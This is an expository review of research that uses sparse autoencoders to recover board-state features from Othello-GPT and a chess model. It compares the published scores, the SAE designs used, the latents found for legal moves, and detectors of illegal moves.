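Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT. The table gives the best score they obtained on each measure. The random-weight row comes from SAEs trained on a network of the same design that had not been trained on Othello.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, random-weight model | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
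| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A position before White's move has 34 discs on average. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the rebuilt board misses between one and two of these discs and includes about as many wrong ones. The corresponding error for the probes would be about one disc in every three boards. We can't tell from the average whether the errors are spread evenly over the board or concentrated on a few squares or in one phase of the game.

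Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between the SAEs' 0.95 and the probes' 0.99 as a sign that SAEs don't capture all the information in the activations. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probes. The probes are trained on the contents of each square, whereas the SAE reconstruction uses only latents with at least 95% precision. Some of the missing discs may be recoverable from the excluded latents.

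The random-weight model is a useful control because its activations still contain the moves. The last move is especially easy to read. When White is about to move, the disc Black has just placed is always "theirs". A dictionary with one latent for each possible last move would therefore get one disc right on every board and make no errors. Its F1 would be $2/(N+1)$ on a board with $N$ discs, or about 0.085 when averaged over the positions before White's moves. The SAE on the random-weight model scored 0.08, so it may have detected little more than the last move. If so, almost all of the 0.95 must come from something Othello-GPT learned in training.

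The coverage of 0.27 is harder to interpret. Discs fill a little over half the board on average in these positions, and each player owns roughly half of them, so a typical property is true about 27% of the time. A latent that is always on would then have an average F1 of about 0.4. The random-weight SAE scored below this, which could be because its dictionary contains no such latent or because of how the code takes the average.

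After finishing the paper, Karvonen ran the same scoring directly on Othello-GPT's MLP neurons, the units in the feed-forward block of each layer. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that the neurons did surprisingly well on both measures, although the SAEs were better at reconstruction. Some of the structure that the SAE latents reveal is therefore already visible in single neurons. The random-weight comparison can't show this, because it changes the model but still uses an SAE.

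The chess model gave a similar pattern, with a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction score of 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to the many latents that respond to a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on E4 and a white knight on F3. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later used both scores to compare five SAE designs on the chess model and found similar peak scores for all five. The two scores may be better at separating a trained model from a random one than at ranking good SAEs.

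### The ceiling on coverage

Cao and colleagues pointed out a problem with the coverage score. The evaluation code hides the "empty" labels, which leaves 128 live properties, but it still divides the sum by 192. The 64 hidden properties contribute nothing to the sum, because no latent can correctly detect a property that is never marked as true. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore score only

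$$\frac{128}{192} \approx 0.667.$$

Cao and colleagues left their coverage values uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the published ones. The ceiling doesn't apply to board reconstruction because that score is not an average over properties. Their reconstruction scores for eight SAEs range from 0.464 to 0.938.

If the published coverage has the same problem, the correct value is 0.52 × 192/128 = 0.78. A latent that is always on could get an F1 of about 0.4, so an average of 0.52 is not much better, whereas 0.78 would mean that many squares have a fairly good latent of their own, even though few of the latents are perfect.

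Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that the published figure needs correcting. First, Cao and colleagues included several SAEs released by Karvonen's group in their sweep, and the highest coverage they found was near 0.5, about the same as the published maximum. If Karvonen's group had divided by 128, their best SAE's coverage should have dropped to about 0.35 when Cao and colleagues divided by 192. This is not conclusive, because Cao and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, which could account for the highest scores.

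The random-weight result also supports this. Dividing by 192 lowers the score of an always-on latent from 0.4 to about 0.27, which matches the published score for the random-weight model. After correction, the model's score would be about 0.4, which an always-on latent would be enough to explain. The match could be a coincidence, since it relies on a rough estimate of how often the properties are true.

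The linear probe is the main difficulty for this account. Its published coverage is 0.99, which would be impossible under a ceiling of 0.667. Either the published scores don't have the ceiling, or Karvonen and colleagues scored the probe differently from the SAEs. There are some hints that they scored it differently. The probe has the same value in both columns of the main table, for both chess and Othello, and a more detailed chess table lists two scores per property for the SAEs but a single F1 for the probe. If they computed one F1 for the probe over the live properties and entered it in both columns, the probe could score 0.99 even if the wrong divisor lowered the SAE scores.

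The README of the released code, Karvonen's *SAE_BoardGameEval*, describes the board as an array with a separate entry for each class of each square. Such an array could easily keep its "empty" entries in the total after the code hides them, but the README doesn't give the divisor behind the published average or explain how the group scored the probe. So 0.78 is the more likely value, but it is unconfirmed. Recomputing the average over 128 properties would be a quick way to check, since the repository contains the data behind the paper's graphs and evaluating an SAE takes only a few minutes.

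The same mistake would matter much less in chess, where "empty" is only one of 13 possible contents of a square. If the chess code treats empty squares the same way, the correction would raise coverage from 0.48 to 0.52. The two games look about equally hard in the published table, but after correction single latents would match squares much better in Othello than in chess.

### Comparison with the count of 9 out of 180

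The study that reported a reconstruction score of 0.95 differs in almost every respect from Huben's study a few months earlier, as the table shows, so its score does not necessarily reverse Huben's result.

| | Huben's first count | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Huben's own, trained on 640,000 games | Li and colleagues' original, trained on 20 million games |
| Latents | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
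| SAE training data | about 21 million activations, with repeats | 300 million activations |
| Encoder and decoder weights | tied | untied |
| Properties | mine, theirs and empty | mine and theirs |
| Measure | number of latents with AUROC above 0.9 | average best F1 (coverage); F1 of the pooled board (reconstruction) |
| Result | 9 of 180 | 0.52; 0.95 |

Another difference is that Huben's main number comes from a single training run, while Karvonen's group reported the best of several hundred SAEs. The best coverage and best reconstruction scores may even come from different SAEs.

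Model quality is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, because Arditi's group got similar results to Huben's on the original model. Untying the weights isn't enough either, since doing so and moving to earlier layers raised Huben's count only to 33. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the improvement. Huben found the most latents around layer 3, while Karvonen's released SAE files are labeled "layer 5", and the later layer should, if anything, have made single squares harder to find.

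That leaves the size of the dictionary, the amount of training data, the newer training methods and the measure. Size and training method both affect the scores, but nobody has varied them on Huben's model to see how the count of 9 would change. The measure can clearly have a large effect, as the four latents for D4 show, but it may not explain most of the difference. Huben's dictionary may have lost much of the information about the board, since its reconstruction was fairly rough and a dictionary that small has far less room for latents that each cover a small share of the cases.

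The causes of the improvement may also depend on each other. A larger dictionary can divide "D4 is mine" among more latents, each reliable in its own situation. This would raise the reconstruction score but could lower the number of latents that pass Huben's test. The benefit of a larger dictionary would then depend on the measure, so we couldn't credit each change with a fixed share of the improvement.

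Coverage is the closest to a direct comparison because it also scores single latents, but an average F1 can't be converted into a count. A coverage of 0.78 could mean that every property has a latent with an F1 of 0.78, or that 100 of the 128 properties have a perfect latent and the other 28 have none. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own SAEs. Counting the latents above an AUROC of 0.9 in the released SAEs, and computing the board reconstruction score for Huben's, would show how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the SAEs.

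## How dictionary design changes recovery

Karvonen's group and Cao's group both kept the model and layer fixed and varied the SAE, so their experiments show how much the board scores depend on the dictionary. Most of the designs they tried are meant to remove a side effect of the standard $L_1$ penalty.

### Shrinkage

The $L_1$ penalty adds a cost for every unit of activation, including activation that the reconstruction needs. Suppose an input contains some direction with strength $c$, and only one latent can represent it. If the loss is the squared error plus the penalty, the best activation $f$ for that latent minimises

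$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which gives $f = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a latent that should have an activation of 10 gets 9, one that should have 1.5 gets 0.5, and anything below 1 disappears. Karvonen's baseline uses the unsquared error, where the amount of shrinkage also depends on how badly the SAE reconstructs the rest of the input. In both cases, raising $\lambda$ to get fewer active latents also makes the remaining ones too small.

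Shrinking all of a latent's activations by the same proportion does not affect the board scores, because they measure each activation relative to the latent's own maximum. A latent that always has 80% of its proper activation is still on at exactly the same positions. Losing weak activations matters more, because the latent is then off at positions where it should have been weakly active.

Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the number $\gamma$ for which $\hat{x}/\gamma$ is closest to $x$, on average over many activations. A value of 1 means no overall shrinkage. They report about 0.98 for chess but about 0.80 for Othello, where dividing by $\gamma$ would enlarge the reconstruction by about a quarter. They suggest that the models or the data may explain the difference. Gated SAEs and p-annealing both reduced shrinkage compared with the standard SAE.

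### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced the Gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It separates the choice of which latents are on from the question of how active they should be. One set of weights computes a gate score for each latent, and another computes its magnitude:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad f = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

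A latent keeps its magnitude if its gate score is positive and drops to zero otherwise. The loss has three terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The penalty applies only to the gate scores, so the magnitudes can take whatever values reconstruct the input best. But the on/off step provides no useful gradient, so the first term can't train the gate. The penalty alone would eventually close every gate. The third term prevents this by using the positive gate scores as activations and measuring how well they reconstruct the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so the shrunken gate scores don't influence the learned directions.

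Gating restores the size of the latents that stay on, but the sparsity penalty can still close the gate of a weak latent. The extra weights also make a forward pass take 50% more compute than in a standard SAE.

### p-annealing

Karvonen's group proposed a change to the penalty instead. At training step $s$ it is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i^{\,p_s},$$

where $p_s$ starts at 1 and falls during training. At $p = 1$ this is the usual $L_1$ penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive activation contributes close to 1, however large it is, so the sum approaches the number of active latents.

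Suppose a dictionary can reconstruct an activation equally well in two ways. The first uses two latents with activations of 3 each, and the second uses three other latents with activations of 2, 2 and 1. The table shows the penalty for each, leaving out $\lambda$.

| $p$ | (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The version with three latents has a lower $L_1$ penalty because its total activation is lower. Once $p$ falls below about 0.67, the version with two latents has the lower penalty.

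Lowering $p$ also reduces shrinkage. The penalty pushes a latent with activation $f$ towards zero with a strength proportional to $f^{\,p-1}$, which is the same for every active latent when $p = 1$. At $p = 0.2$, the push is about 15 times stronger at an activation of 0.1 than at an activation of 3, so weak latents tend to switch off while strong ones shrink little.

Karvonen's group kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then lowered it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training, because early experiments that started with a low $p$ tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Training on 300 million activations in batches of 8,192 takes about 36,600 steps, so the preference in the example would flip a little after step 20,000.

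Changing $p$ also changes the size of the sum, and with a constant $\lambda$ the penalty was far too weak early in training. The results were worse than with a constant $p$. The group fixed this by rescaling the coefficient at each update,

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}},$$

with both sums taken over all latents in a queue of recent batches. The total penalty on those batches is then the same before and after the change in $p$. Since p-annealing only affects the penalty, it also works with a Gated SAE, where it replaces the $L_1$ term on the gate scores.

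### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this older idea to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They point out that it avoids the bias towards small activations and lets researchers choose $L_0$ directly. With an $L_1$ penalty, researchers have to try different values of $\lambda$ and see how many latents stay active.

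With a fixed $k$, every input uses the same number of latents. This would suit a dictionary that uses one latent per square, since every board has 64 squares. But if latents represent groups of discs, an opening position with five discs may need fewer latents than a nearly full board. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ is only the average per input. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a fixed threshold replaces this rule after training, because otherwise a latent's activation on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch.

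Some evidence suggests that TopK also helps single latents match squares. In the layer-3 experiments on the weaker copy of Othello-GPT, the standard penalty gave latents with an AUROC above 0.9 for 29 properties. The best TopK dictionary, with $k = 85$, raised this to 34, although 15% of its latents never fired. A "leaky" version with $k = 70$, which scaled the activations outside the top $k$ down to at most 0.5 instead of removing them, reached 45. AUROC may favour this version because even a very weak activation helps to rank positions that would otherwise tie at zero. The settings came from a small manual search, so these counts justify further study of the methods but don't reliably rank them.

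### SpaDE

In all the designs above, a latent responds when the activation points far enough along some direction. SpaDE, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Projecting Assumptions*, uses distance instead. Each latent has a prototype $a_i$, a point in activation space, and its score is higher the closer the input is to that point:

$$s_i = -\kappa \lVert x - a_i \rVert_2^2, \qquad f_i = \max(0,\, s_i - \tau).$$

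The scale $\kappa$ is learned, and the cutoff $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the activations add up to 1, a step called sparsemax. For example, scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −1.7 give a cutoff of −0.9 and activations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Distant prototypes therefore get activations of exactly zero without an $L_1$ penalty. In the version that Cao and colleagues trained on Othello-GPT, the loss has an extra term that penalizes using latents whose points lie far from the input.

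SpaDE assumes that different concepts lie at a distance from each other, which is questionable for single squares. Two positions can both have the current player's disc on D4 but differ almost everywhere else, so their activations may be far apart. A prototype seems better suited to a cluster of similar boards than to one disc that appears on many different boards. Cao and colleagues introduced CosineSpaDE, which replaces distance with cosine similarity.

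### Four methods and two dictionary sizes

Karvonen's group trained standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, at two dictionary sizes and many penalty strengths. Besides the two board scores, they measured $L_0$ and loss recovered, which shows how well Othello-GPT predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

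Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

Standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant $L_1$ penalty, both on these usual measures and on coverage. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs trained without p-annealing. Karvonen and colleagues also write that p-annealing clearly improves on Gated SAEs on the board scores, which is hard to reconcile with "comparable". Karvonen's blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, ranks p-annealing higher, but based on the chess results. For Othello, it is safer to treat the two methods as equal, which makes p-annealing the better choice because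 it needs less compute.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, $L_0$ and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction. A small part of the coverage gain could come from choosing the best latent out of a larger set, even if the latents are no better on average. This can't easily explain the reconstruction gain, because latents labeled by luck produce errors on new games. More likely, the larger dictionary has room for latents that reliably indicate discs in situations the smaller one doesn't cover.

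Larger dictionaries can also lower coverage. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how a general latent can split into narrower ones, or stop firing in cases where a more specific latent takes over, which leaves no single latent that catches all the cases. In Othello, going from 4,096 to 8,192 latents evidently didn't cause enough of this to cancel the gains. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent it by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few thousand latents, for example, must reconstruct the input without the rest. On the chess model, where all the designs peaked at similar scores, Matryoshka SAEs fell slightly behind when more than about 150 latents were active. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also used the coverage score to evaluate a new design, again on chess, so neither result shows how the design would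 do on Othello-GPT.

The number of active latents ($L_0$) also matters. Across many SAEs, loss recovered rises steeply with $L_0$ at first and then flattens. Both board scores were best around the elbow of this curve, where an SAE gets most of the available fidelity with few active latents. Karvonen's group also found the latents there easiest to interpret when inspecting them by hand. Researchers already preferred SAEs from this region, and the board scores provided some independent support for that preference.

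### Eight designs at similar sparsity

Cao and colleagues compared more designs in 2026 to find out which latent space was best for detecting illegal moves. They had to match sparsity first because, with default settings, their eight SAEs had from 32.5 to 1,808 active latents on average, so any difference between them could have come from sparsity instead of design.

They started from a grid of 516 trained SAEs and used the half with 8,192 latents. Combining runs that differed only in their random seed left 257 configurations. They put coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained on a common scale, then picked the configuration with the best average for each of the eight designs. They averaged the $L_0$ (number of active latents) of these eight configurations, which gave 219.16, and replaced each configuration with the SAE of the same design whose $L_0$ was closest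 to that average. The selected SAEs had $L_0$ values between 183.79 and 260.13.

| Design | What limits the active latents | Trained by | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $L_1$ penalty | Karvonen's group | raw |
| p-annealing | penalty with falling $p$ | Karvonen's group | raw |
| Gated | $L_1$ penalty on gate scores | Karvonen's group | raw |
| Gated with p-annealing | falling $p$ on gate scores | Karvonen's group | raw |
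| TopK | fixed number per input | Karvonen's group | raw |
| BatchTopK | average of 220 per input | Cao and colleagues | standardised |
| SpaDE | sparsemax over distances | Cao and colleagues | standardised |
| CosineSpaDE | sparsemax over cosine similarity | Cao and colleagues | standardised |

Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across dictionaries of the same size with roughly the same number of latents active at a time. If we assume that the pooled predictions have a precision of 0.95, the lowest score corresponds to finding about 31% of the discs and the highest to about 93%.

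It's less clear how much of this difference comes from the designs. The five SAEs from Karvonen's group take the raw residual stream as input. For their own SAEs, Cao and colleagues subtracted the mean activation and rescaled the result to a standard average size. They gave each SAE the kind of input it had seen in training, which is the fair way to run them, but a gap between TopK and BatchTopK, for example, could still come from the difference in input rather than the batch rule.

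Because the SAEs are matched only on sparsity, they may also differ in how well they reconstruct activations overall. A low board score could then reflect poor reconstruction rather than latents that represent the board unusually. The sparsity target may also suit some designs better than others. CosineSpaDE can't go much above 183 active latents at any setting, so it is at the edge of its range, while other designs may have had to move away from their best sparsity level.

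An $L_0$ of 219 is high for a 512-dimensional activation and more than three times what a dictionary with one latent per square would need. Two of the four measures used to choose the winners, loss recovered and variance explained, tend to improve as more latents become active, which probably raised the target. In the Matryoshka comparison on the chess model, the best board scores came at 150 active latents or fewer. If Othello-GPT is similar, the designs could score closer together at a lower $L_0$, or rank in a different order.

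## Latents for legal moves, flipped discs and rule violations

Othello-GPT only has to predict the next move, so latents for legal moves are at least as natural to expect as latents for the contents of squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that the model learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves because the moves in its training games are random.

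The model computes a score for each move $m$, called its logit, from the final residual stream $x$ after a normalisation step:

$$\text{logit}_m = u_m \cdot x .$$

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. To put 99.9% of the probability on 10 legal moves out of 60, it has to make a legal move's logit about 8.5 higher than an illegal move's. By the last layer, the legality of each move $m$ must therefore make a large difference along a fixed direction $u_m$. An SAE has plenty of room for these directions, since 60 of the 1,024 latents would be enough, as Huben pointed out.

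### Telling "legal" from "empty"

Huben found many latents that scored well as detectors of legal moves, but some of them actually detected empty squares. A move is legal only if its square is empty, so a latent for "empty" never misses a legal move. It is wrong only when the square is empty but a move there would flank no opposing discs.

Suppose a square is filled in 80 of 100 positions and empty in 20, and moving there is legal in 10 of those 20. A latent fires whenever the square is empty, always with the same strength. To score it as a detector of legal moves, we compare the 10 legal positions with the other 90. The latent ranks the legal position higher in every comparison with the 80 filled positions, and ties with the 10 that are empty but illegal. Its AUROC is

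$$\frac{80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10}{90} \approx 0.94,$$

which passes Huben's cutoff of 0.9, even though half of the latent's firings are at positions where the move is illegal.

The problem is smaller for squares that stay empty longer. If a square is empty in 60 positions and legal in 15 of them, the same kind of latent scores only 0.74. The confusion should therefore be worst for squares that fill early, such as those around the centre. Huben's SAEs also produced latents for "empty" most reliably on those squares. Latent 722, Huben's example of a clearly confounded latent, concerns a square next to the centre.

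Huben separated latents for "empty" from latents for "legal" by plotting how strongly each one fires. When the square is empty, a latent for "empty" has the same distribution of activations whether or not the move is legal, while a latent for "legal" stays near zero if the move is illegal. We can also distinguish them with a single number, the AUROC computed using only positions where the square is empty. This table shows the scores for ideal latents of both kinds in the first example.

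| The latent fires when the square is | AUROC for "empty" | AUROC for "legal" | AUROC for "legal", empty positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| a legal move | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the last column needs a control for the move number. Nanda and colleagues note that an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on, so a latent that only tracks the stage of the game could score above 0.5 there too. Huben showed that legal-move latents are hard to identify, but published no count of those that remain after removing the confounded ones.

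*Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks* describes a latent that fired mainly when the next move was near G4, which is similarly ambiguous. Late in a game, the next move must be on one of the few empty squares, so a latent that fires when most of the empty squares are near G4 would also fire mainly when the next move is near G4.

Stable discs, which can't flip for the rest of the game, pose the reverse problem, because a stable disc always stands on a filled square. Du and colleagues found the most matches for stability in the second to fourth layers, where one latent scored above 0.8 for 26 different squares. The latent has only one activation per position, so it can't show which of the 26 squares hold stable discs. Its strongest matches were all on the edge of the board, and it may only track how full the edge is. Du and colleagues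 also found that results varied between random seeds, and they acknowledge that their "stability" latents may combine simpler features, such as discs in the corners or on the edges.

### Dictionaries on every attention and MLP layer

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported latents for legal moves and several other parts of the game a few weeks before Huben's study. They trained their own, smaller Othello-GPT on about a billion games. The model has 6 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters, and it predicts a legal move 99.5% of the time. They left out dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, because it encourages the network to store the same information in several places.

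Huben trained an SAE on the whole residual stream, whereas He and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each of these dictionaries shows what one component adds to the residual stream, which makes it easier to trace a latent back to its causes. Each has 1,024 latents and untied weights, and was trained with an $L_1$ penalty.

Each latent's name gives its layer (counted from 0), component and number, so L5M733 is latent 733 of the MLP in layer 5, and L1A626 is latent 626 of the attention in layer 1. Square labels use letters for rows and numbers for columns, so "a-4" is not the A4 of standard Othello notation.

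| What the latent responds to | Where most of them are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current move, sometimes with a flip | attention and MLP in layer 0 | L0M996: move at a-4 that flips the disc above |
| The owner of a disc | attention in layer 1 to MLP in layer 4 | L1A626: f-1 is the opponent's; L1M158: e-2 is one's own |
| An empty square | attention in layer 5 | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| A legal move | MLP in layer 5 | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

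In their worked example, He and colleagues count discs as "own" if they belong to the player who has just moved. If they use the same convention in the inventory, L1A626 detects a disc that belongs to the player to move ("mine"), and L1M158 detects one that belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). The two conventions describe the same directions with the labels swapped, except when a player forfeits a turn.

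Some latents for the current move also depend on which disc the move flips. L0M195 responds to a move at c-1 that flips the disc to the right, while L0M205 responds to a move there that flips the disc diagonally above to the right. He et al. also trace one flip back to earlier latents for the discs in the row.

The order of the layers makes sense for predicting legal moves, since the model processes the latest move, updates the owners of the discs, and then combines them with the empty squares. The model may identify empty squares before layer 5, despite the latents found there. In the original Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues distinguished empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads, compared with 76.8% before them. These heads copy earlier moves to later positions. The vector they write for a move points almost opposite to the probe's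 "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, so "empty" is close to "nobody has played here yet". If the smaller model works the same way, the attention in layer 5 probably supplies this information again for the last MLP, which needs it to determine the legal moves.

L5M733 also has a direct connection to the model's output. The MLP in layer 5 is the last component before the logits, so a latent with activation $f$ and direction $d$ adds roughly

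$$f\,(u_m \cdot d)$$

to the logit of move $m$, if we treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling. He and colleagues report that the legal-move latents raise the logits of their own moves in this way. This is evidence that the model uses these directions for its predictions, but it doesn't rule out Huben's problem, because a latent for "b-3 is empty" could also raise the logit of b-3.

### How reliable the labels are

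To label a latent, He et al. took the 2,048 positions with its highest activations out of 1.2 million. They plotted statistics for these positions, including the current moves, the legal moves, the average contents of each square and the number of flips on each square. For L0A622, all 2,048 positions came right after a move at f-1. He et al. preferred these summaries to looking at single boards, where it is easy to see patterns that don't hold in general.

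The method can also help distinguish latents for legal moves from latents for empty squares. If b-3 is a legal move in nearly all of a latent's top positions, the latent is probably not just detecting that b-3 is empty, since b-3 would then be empty but illegal in many of them. But the top 2,048 positions are only 0.17% of the total. If b-3 is legal in 15% of all positions, the top positions include about 1% of the cases that a latent for "b-3 is legal" should detect. The labels therefore describe a latent only when it is most active, and don't give its precision at lower activations or its recall.

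About 75% of the latents in each dictionary never fired in a test on 50,000 inputs, leaving around 256 in use. In the later MLPs, the average number of active latents came close to 128, the dimension of the residual stream, so up to about half of the latents in use were active at once. He et al. think their sparsity penalty was probably too weak, but they mostly attribute the high number of active latents to Othello, where many facts about the board are true at the same time.

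The density matters most for the legal-move latents, which are in the last MLP. Only 10 of them are needed for a position with 10 legal moves. If 100 or more latents are active, most must represent something else or repeat the same information. Both may be true, since He and colleagues found many latents with the same or nearly the same meaning when they traced a latent in layer 2. Fitting explicit game rules to every latent, as *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* does for a model of 6×6 Othello, would describe the latents more completely than a list of examples.

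### What "all types of features" means

He et al. write that their dictionaries find "all" types of features that earlier researchers had found with probes. This is compatible with Huben's 9 out of 180, because He et al. counted kinds of features, and one convincing latent is enough to establish a kind. L5A336, for example, is a latent for one square being empty, but they did not report what fraction of the squares had a latent of each kind.

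By this standard, Huben's SAEs also came close to finding all types of square contents. They had good latents for several empty squares and, with some random seeds, for "mine" or "theirs" on corner squares. The difference in wording is therefore weak evidence of which dictionaries were better. A fair comparison would apply Huben's AUROC test to the dictionaries of He and colleagues, though the dictionaries would still come from different models and from different points within them.

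In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, as well as the contents of each square. The F1 score for flipped discs rose from 0.75 in the first layer to 0.97 in the sixth. To check that the model uses this information, they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a just-flipped disc from the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Editing "mine" and "theirs" directly had a stronger effect, leaving an average of 0.10 errors.

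The flip latents in the inventory don't exactly match these probes. Each probe classifies whether a given disc has flipped, whatever move caused it, while L0M996 fires only when the move is at a-4 and flips the disc above. A disc in the middle of the board can be flipped by moves on any side of it, near or far, so detecting all of its flips would take many latents like L0M996.

The dictionary for the first MLP can contain latents for a move flipping the neighbouring disc in a given direction, but it has too few latents to give every combination of square and direction its own. Such a flip is possible only if there are at least two squares beyond the move in that direction, which gives 304 combinations across the 60 squares where players can move. The dictionary has about 256 working latents, some of which respond to other things, so it must leave out some combinations or cover several with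 one latent.

### Detecting illegal moves

The legal-move latents concern which moves a player can make next. Cao and colleagues instead asked whether we can tell from the activations after a move if that move was legal. They divided illegal moves into three classes.

- **R1:** the square is already occupied.
- **R2:** the square is empty, but the move flanks no opposing discs.
- **R3:** the move would have been legal for the other player.

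R3 moves also fail to flank any opposing discs, so they are strictly a special case of R2, but they are a separate class in the experiments. Othello-GPT rarely breaks any of the rules. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 885 contained no illegal move. To get enough examples of violations, they took real games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one.

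They first trained supervised linear probes on pairs of sequences that were identical up to the move in question. The probe that separated legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89% on new games. A probe that also predicted the class was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on R1, even though playing on an occupied square seems the easiest violation to detect.

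Cao and colleagues also report that the directions for the three classes point away from each other, which they attribute to the fact that a move can't belong to two classes at once. Their method partly causes this result, because they subtract the average of the four probe directions (legal, R1, R2 and R3) from each one, and four vectors that sum to zero must have negative pairwise dot products on average.

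Their other detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation $z_t$ moves from one position to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compares this distance with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same move number in legal games:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The minus sign means that an unusually short step gives a high value. The final score compares $\bar g_{\text{after}}$, the average of these values over the four steps starting at move $t$, with $\bar g_{\text{before}}$, their average over the four steps before it:

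$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{after}} - \bar g_{\text{before}}\big).$$

For example, if the steps before the move have their normal length and the next four average half a standard deviation too short, the score is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$. Cao and colleagues count a move as illegal if its score is above 0.618, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

They tested the score on 500 games, replacing one move with either an illegal move or a different legal one and keeping all the other moves. The later moves may not fit the new board in either case, so this mismatch alone can't explain a difference in score between illegal and legal replacements. When they compared two legal replacements, the score was no better than chance.

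| Method | Activations | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, with labels | residual stream | all violations | 0.94 |
| Step length | residual stream | all violations | 0.68 |
| Step length | residual stream | R1 only | 0.60 |
| Step length | residual stream | R2 only | 0.76 |
| Step length | latents of a Gated SAE | all violations | about 0.75 |

Nobody has established why illegal moves lead to shorter steps. The model may have less of its board representation to update, because a move that flanks nothing also flips nothing. This would fit the weaker result for R1, because a disc placed on an occupied square can still flank opposing discs, and the model might represent those discs as flipped even though the move is illegal.

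The score is too inaccurate to monitor real games. At the chosen threshold, it flags about two thirds of illegal moves but also about a third of legal ones. With 50 scored moves per game, 1,000 generated games would produce roughly 16,000 false alarms, although only 115 of those games contain an illegal move. In the test with replaced moves, 37% of the legal replacements scored above the threshold.

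### What the SAE adds

For the last row of the table, Cao and colleagues measured the step between two lists of latent activations rather than between two residual streams. Several of their eight sparsity-matched SAEs did better than the raw activations on this measure. The Gated SAE's 0.75 is probably slightly too high, because it was the best of the eight on the same 500 games used for the comparison.

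The SAE can't add information about legality, because it computes its latents from the residual stream alone. The supervised probe's 0.94 shows that the residual stream already contained much more of this information than the step length captured. Measuring steps in the latents gives more weight to changes in which latents are active, even if those latents have similar directions. For example, if one latent with an activation of 1 switches off, another switches on with the same activation, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the reconstructed activation moves by only 0.45, but the list of latent activations moves by 1.41.

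The improvement doesn't show that the SAE has a latent for each rule, or for illegal moves in general. The step length combines the changes across all 8,192 latents, so it is the same whether one latent changes by 1 or 100 latents change by 0.1 each. The score also can't be used to tell which rule a move broke.

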